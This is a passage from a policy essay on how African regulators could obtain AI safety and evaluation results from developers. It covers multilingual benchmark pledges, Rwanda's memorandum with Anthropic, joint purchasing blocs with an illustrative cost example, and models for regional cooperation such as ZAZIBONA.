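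Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the commitment as a major advance but listed what could make it a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translated tests can also miss what local users need to know. For example, an English health benchmark translated for India may contain few of the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis. Companies that give researchers access can still choose their own evaluators. Bhatia and colleagues want independent evaluations and periodic publication of detailed results, even when companies do the testing themselves.

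They also describe a better way to write the tests. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with India's community health workers, who know which terms people use and how long an answer should be. Rwanda has tens of thousands of community health workers who could help build one for Kinyarwanda. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced work on local evaluations with three Indian organisations at the time of the summit, so an African government asking for similar work could point to a precedent.

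As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a company delivering a result under either commitment. The usage figures are not due until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary OECD questionnaire with public but self-reported answers.

African regulators can still use the pledges now. They could write jointly to the signatories and ask which African languages each has run evaluations in since February, which dangers it tested for, and what it found. Failing to answer would count against a company more than usual, because it has publicly promised to do this work.

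### Agreements with one government

Some AI developers sign agreements directly with African governments. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda, covering health, education and the wider public sector. Software developers in government get Claude, training and usage credits, and the health ministry gets help with goals such as eliminating cervical cancer. Rwanda may gain a lot, but the agreement as announced gives it no right to evaluation records, incident reports or early access to new models.

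A memorandum can provide for sharing technical information, as Britain's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI does for the AI Security Institute. Britain had an institute that could use the information, and OpenAI wanted to expand in the country. Rwanda has less to offer commercially, but Anthropic needs to learn where Claude fails in Kinyarwanda and in clinics with unreliable electricity, and it can do so if Rwandan nurses and teachers use Claude every day. In return, Rwanda could ask for test results when its memorandum with Anthropic comes up for renewal, or through a short annex before then.

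Even with better terms, an agreement like this may not inform a regulator. The ministry that signs it usually wants to promote AI, and the authority that would act on a bad test result may never see the correspondence. The agreement would need to name Rwanda's data protection authority as a recipient. It would also need to let neighbouring countries see the results, or each would have to negotiate its own access.

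### Buying together

In an Atlantic Council essay published after the June suspension of Anthropic's models, Yasmine Abdillahi argues that African countries that negotiate separately do so from weakness and accept poor terms. She wants them to negotiate as a bloc, which could form through the African Union, a subregional body or the continental free trade area. Its immediate aim would be continued access to models, but it could also ask for disclosure.

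Abdillahi gives the example of the loosening of US encryption controls. The European Union pressed for it as a bloc and secured it for its own members first, and African states benefited later. This supports the case for bargaining together, but it also shows that countries outside a bloc can sometimes get much the same result by waiting, which tempts any government that doubts the effort is worthwhile.

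Abdillahi also suggests that African governments could require frontier AI companies to open a regional headquarters before serving banks, hospitals and other regulated sectors. The aim is to reduce dependence on distant servers, though Abdillahi accepts that a US order could still reach an American company's machines in Africa. The requirement might also improve disclosure, because regulators could send demands for records to the headquarters, and its staff and assets would be within reach of a local court. However, some companies would stay away, or arrive later with useful products for clinics and farms.

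Governments could get similar leverage as customers, and they would have more if they bargained together, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that preparing a confidential file of test results costs a developer $2 million, mostly in staff time and commercial risk, and that it can send the same file to any number of governments. Each of ten African governments buys services that earn the developer $500,000 in profit.

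If one government refuses to buy without the file, the developer will not produce it, because losing the sale costs $500,000 and producing the file costs $2 million. If all ten governments refuse together, the developer stands to lose $5 million, so it will produce the file.

However, the developer could break up the bloc by offering each of the ten governments a $50,000 discount to drop the demand. The discounts would total $500,000, a quarter of the cost of the file. A finance minister who expects the others to accept would do better to accept too, because a government that holds out alone gets neither the file nor the discount.

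The governments could make the file a condition of bidding, so that no official can later trade it away for a lower price. They could also require a developer that gives the file to one member to give it to every member that can keep it confidential. South Africa, with its large banks and state budget, might then obtain disclosure for Malawi that Malawi could never get alone. However, the developer would have more reason to resist South Africa's request, because it would be answering ten governments at once.

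The tender should also require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model inside an existing subscription, and to let public bodies test the product and publish the results. Many ministries buy through a reseller or get a model as part of office software, so the seller may not have the developer's records. The contract would have to require the seller to obtain them.

African governments have organised joint purchases quickly before. In November 2020 the African Union set up a team to acquire Covid-19 vaccines, and by the end of March 2021 its purchasing trust had ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, with an option on 180 million more. A $2 billion guarantee from the African Export-Import Bank made the order credible. The joint order secured a contract but not early delivery. Shipments began only in August, and by the end of that month the European Union had fully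 vaccinated 70 per cent of its adults.

An African bloc would also be a smaller market for AI than its population suggests. Africa's combined GDP is around $3 trillion, somewhat less than France's. A market that size should be enough to get a standard file of test results from developers, but probably not to make one delay a worldwide release.

Buying together might also reduce the risk of retaliation. Dias points out that most developing economies couldn't withstand the pressure the EU has faced over its AI Act, especially those that depend on aid. A purchasing condition is less provocative than a law because it applies only to companies that want the contract. The US government could still object, but it would be harder to single out Kenya for a clause that ten countries had adopted.

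### Slow institutions and rival hosts

The African Union usually moves much more slowly than it did in the emergency purchase of vaccines. Its convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, came into force only in June 2023. The treaty for an African Medicines Agency dates from February 2019 and came into force in November 2021, but the agency did not get its first director-general until 2025. An AI safety institute started now on the agency's timetable would be ready to hire in about 2032.

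Segun and colleagues propose a yearly forum of all 55 African Union members (the 54 countries counted here plus the Sahrawi Republic), and one of its jobs would be to negotiate with technology companies. The forum has a related problem, because it would meet too rarely to negotiate over each new model. If it met each January, it would not have met during the five months between Claude Fable 5 and its successor. It could set standard terms once a year, but a permanent office would have to use them.

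National interests are also an obstacle. Several governments that would like to host the institute also compete to attract data centres and regional headquarters. A country hoping for a large investment from Microsoft has a reason to prefer a lenient institute. Egypt might welcome tests of ChatGPT more than tests of Karnak, its own national model. Letting the institute publish results without approval from its host or the country that built the model would help, but governments may be reluctant to fund a body with that much freedom.

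If African members don't pay for the institute, donors will. Canada and Britain already support the Cape Town hub, and a French state agency co-produced the proposal for the $200 million fund. Donor money is easier to defend than money from developers, which brings a risk of corporate capture, but donors have their own priorities. A British minister may prefer research on security, and a European donor may prefer regulators who copy the EU's rules. Donors can also leave when their budgets shrink. African members could pay for the core staff themselves, so that the institute could lose a donor without having to close. A team of ten at $50,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, or $50,000 per country if ten countries shared the cost.

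iAfrica also reports that the Lawyers Hub and the French agency want a regular dialogue between African and European data protection authorities. This might be worth more than the fund to a regulator seeking private information, because it could prepare the confidentiality arrangements that Europe requires before sharing files. But companies send their safety reports on frontier models to the AI Office in Brussels, so the dialogue would have to include its officials as well.

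Shared AI institutions already duplicate one another's work. Besides the Africa AI Council and the AI Leaders Collective, the African Union has an advisory group on AI, peace and security, and the East African Community has adopted its own AI fund and coordination framework. At the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. In October another advisory council, with six members and no regulatory role, began work on AI and democracy, according to iAfrica's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*. Some overlap is useful because independent examiners catch each other's mistakes, but these bodies mainly advise, fund or coordinate. They also draw on the same few experts, so another council would take up more of those experts' time without adding any model testing.

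Regulators could start with a few countries instead of waiting for a continental agency, as medicines authorities did. In 2013 the authorities of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing applications together under the name ZAZIBONA, taken from the first letters of the countries' names. Other countries joined later. Assessors from one country write the first report, assessors from another check it, the members discuss it, and each authority makes its own decision. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could begin the same way with one Swahili fraud test, written by their own investigators and run on the next chatbot their banks want to buy.
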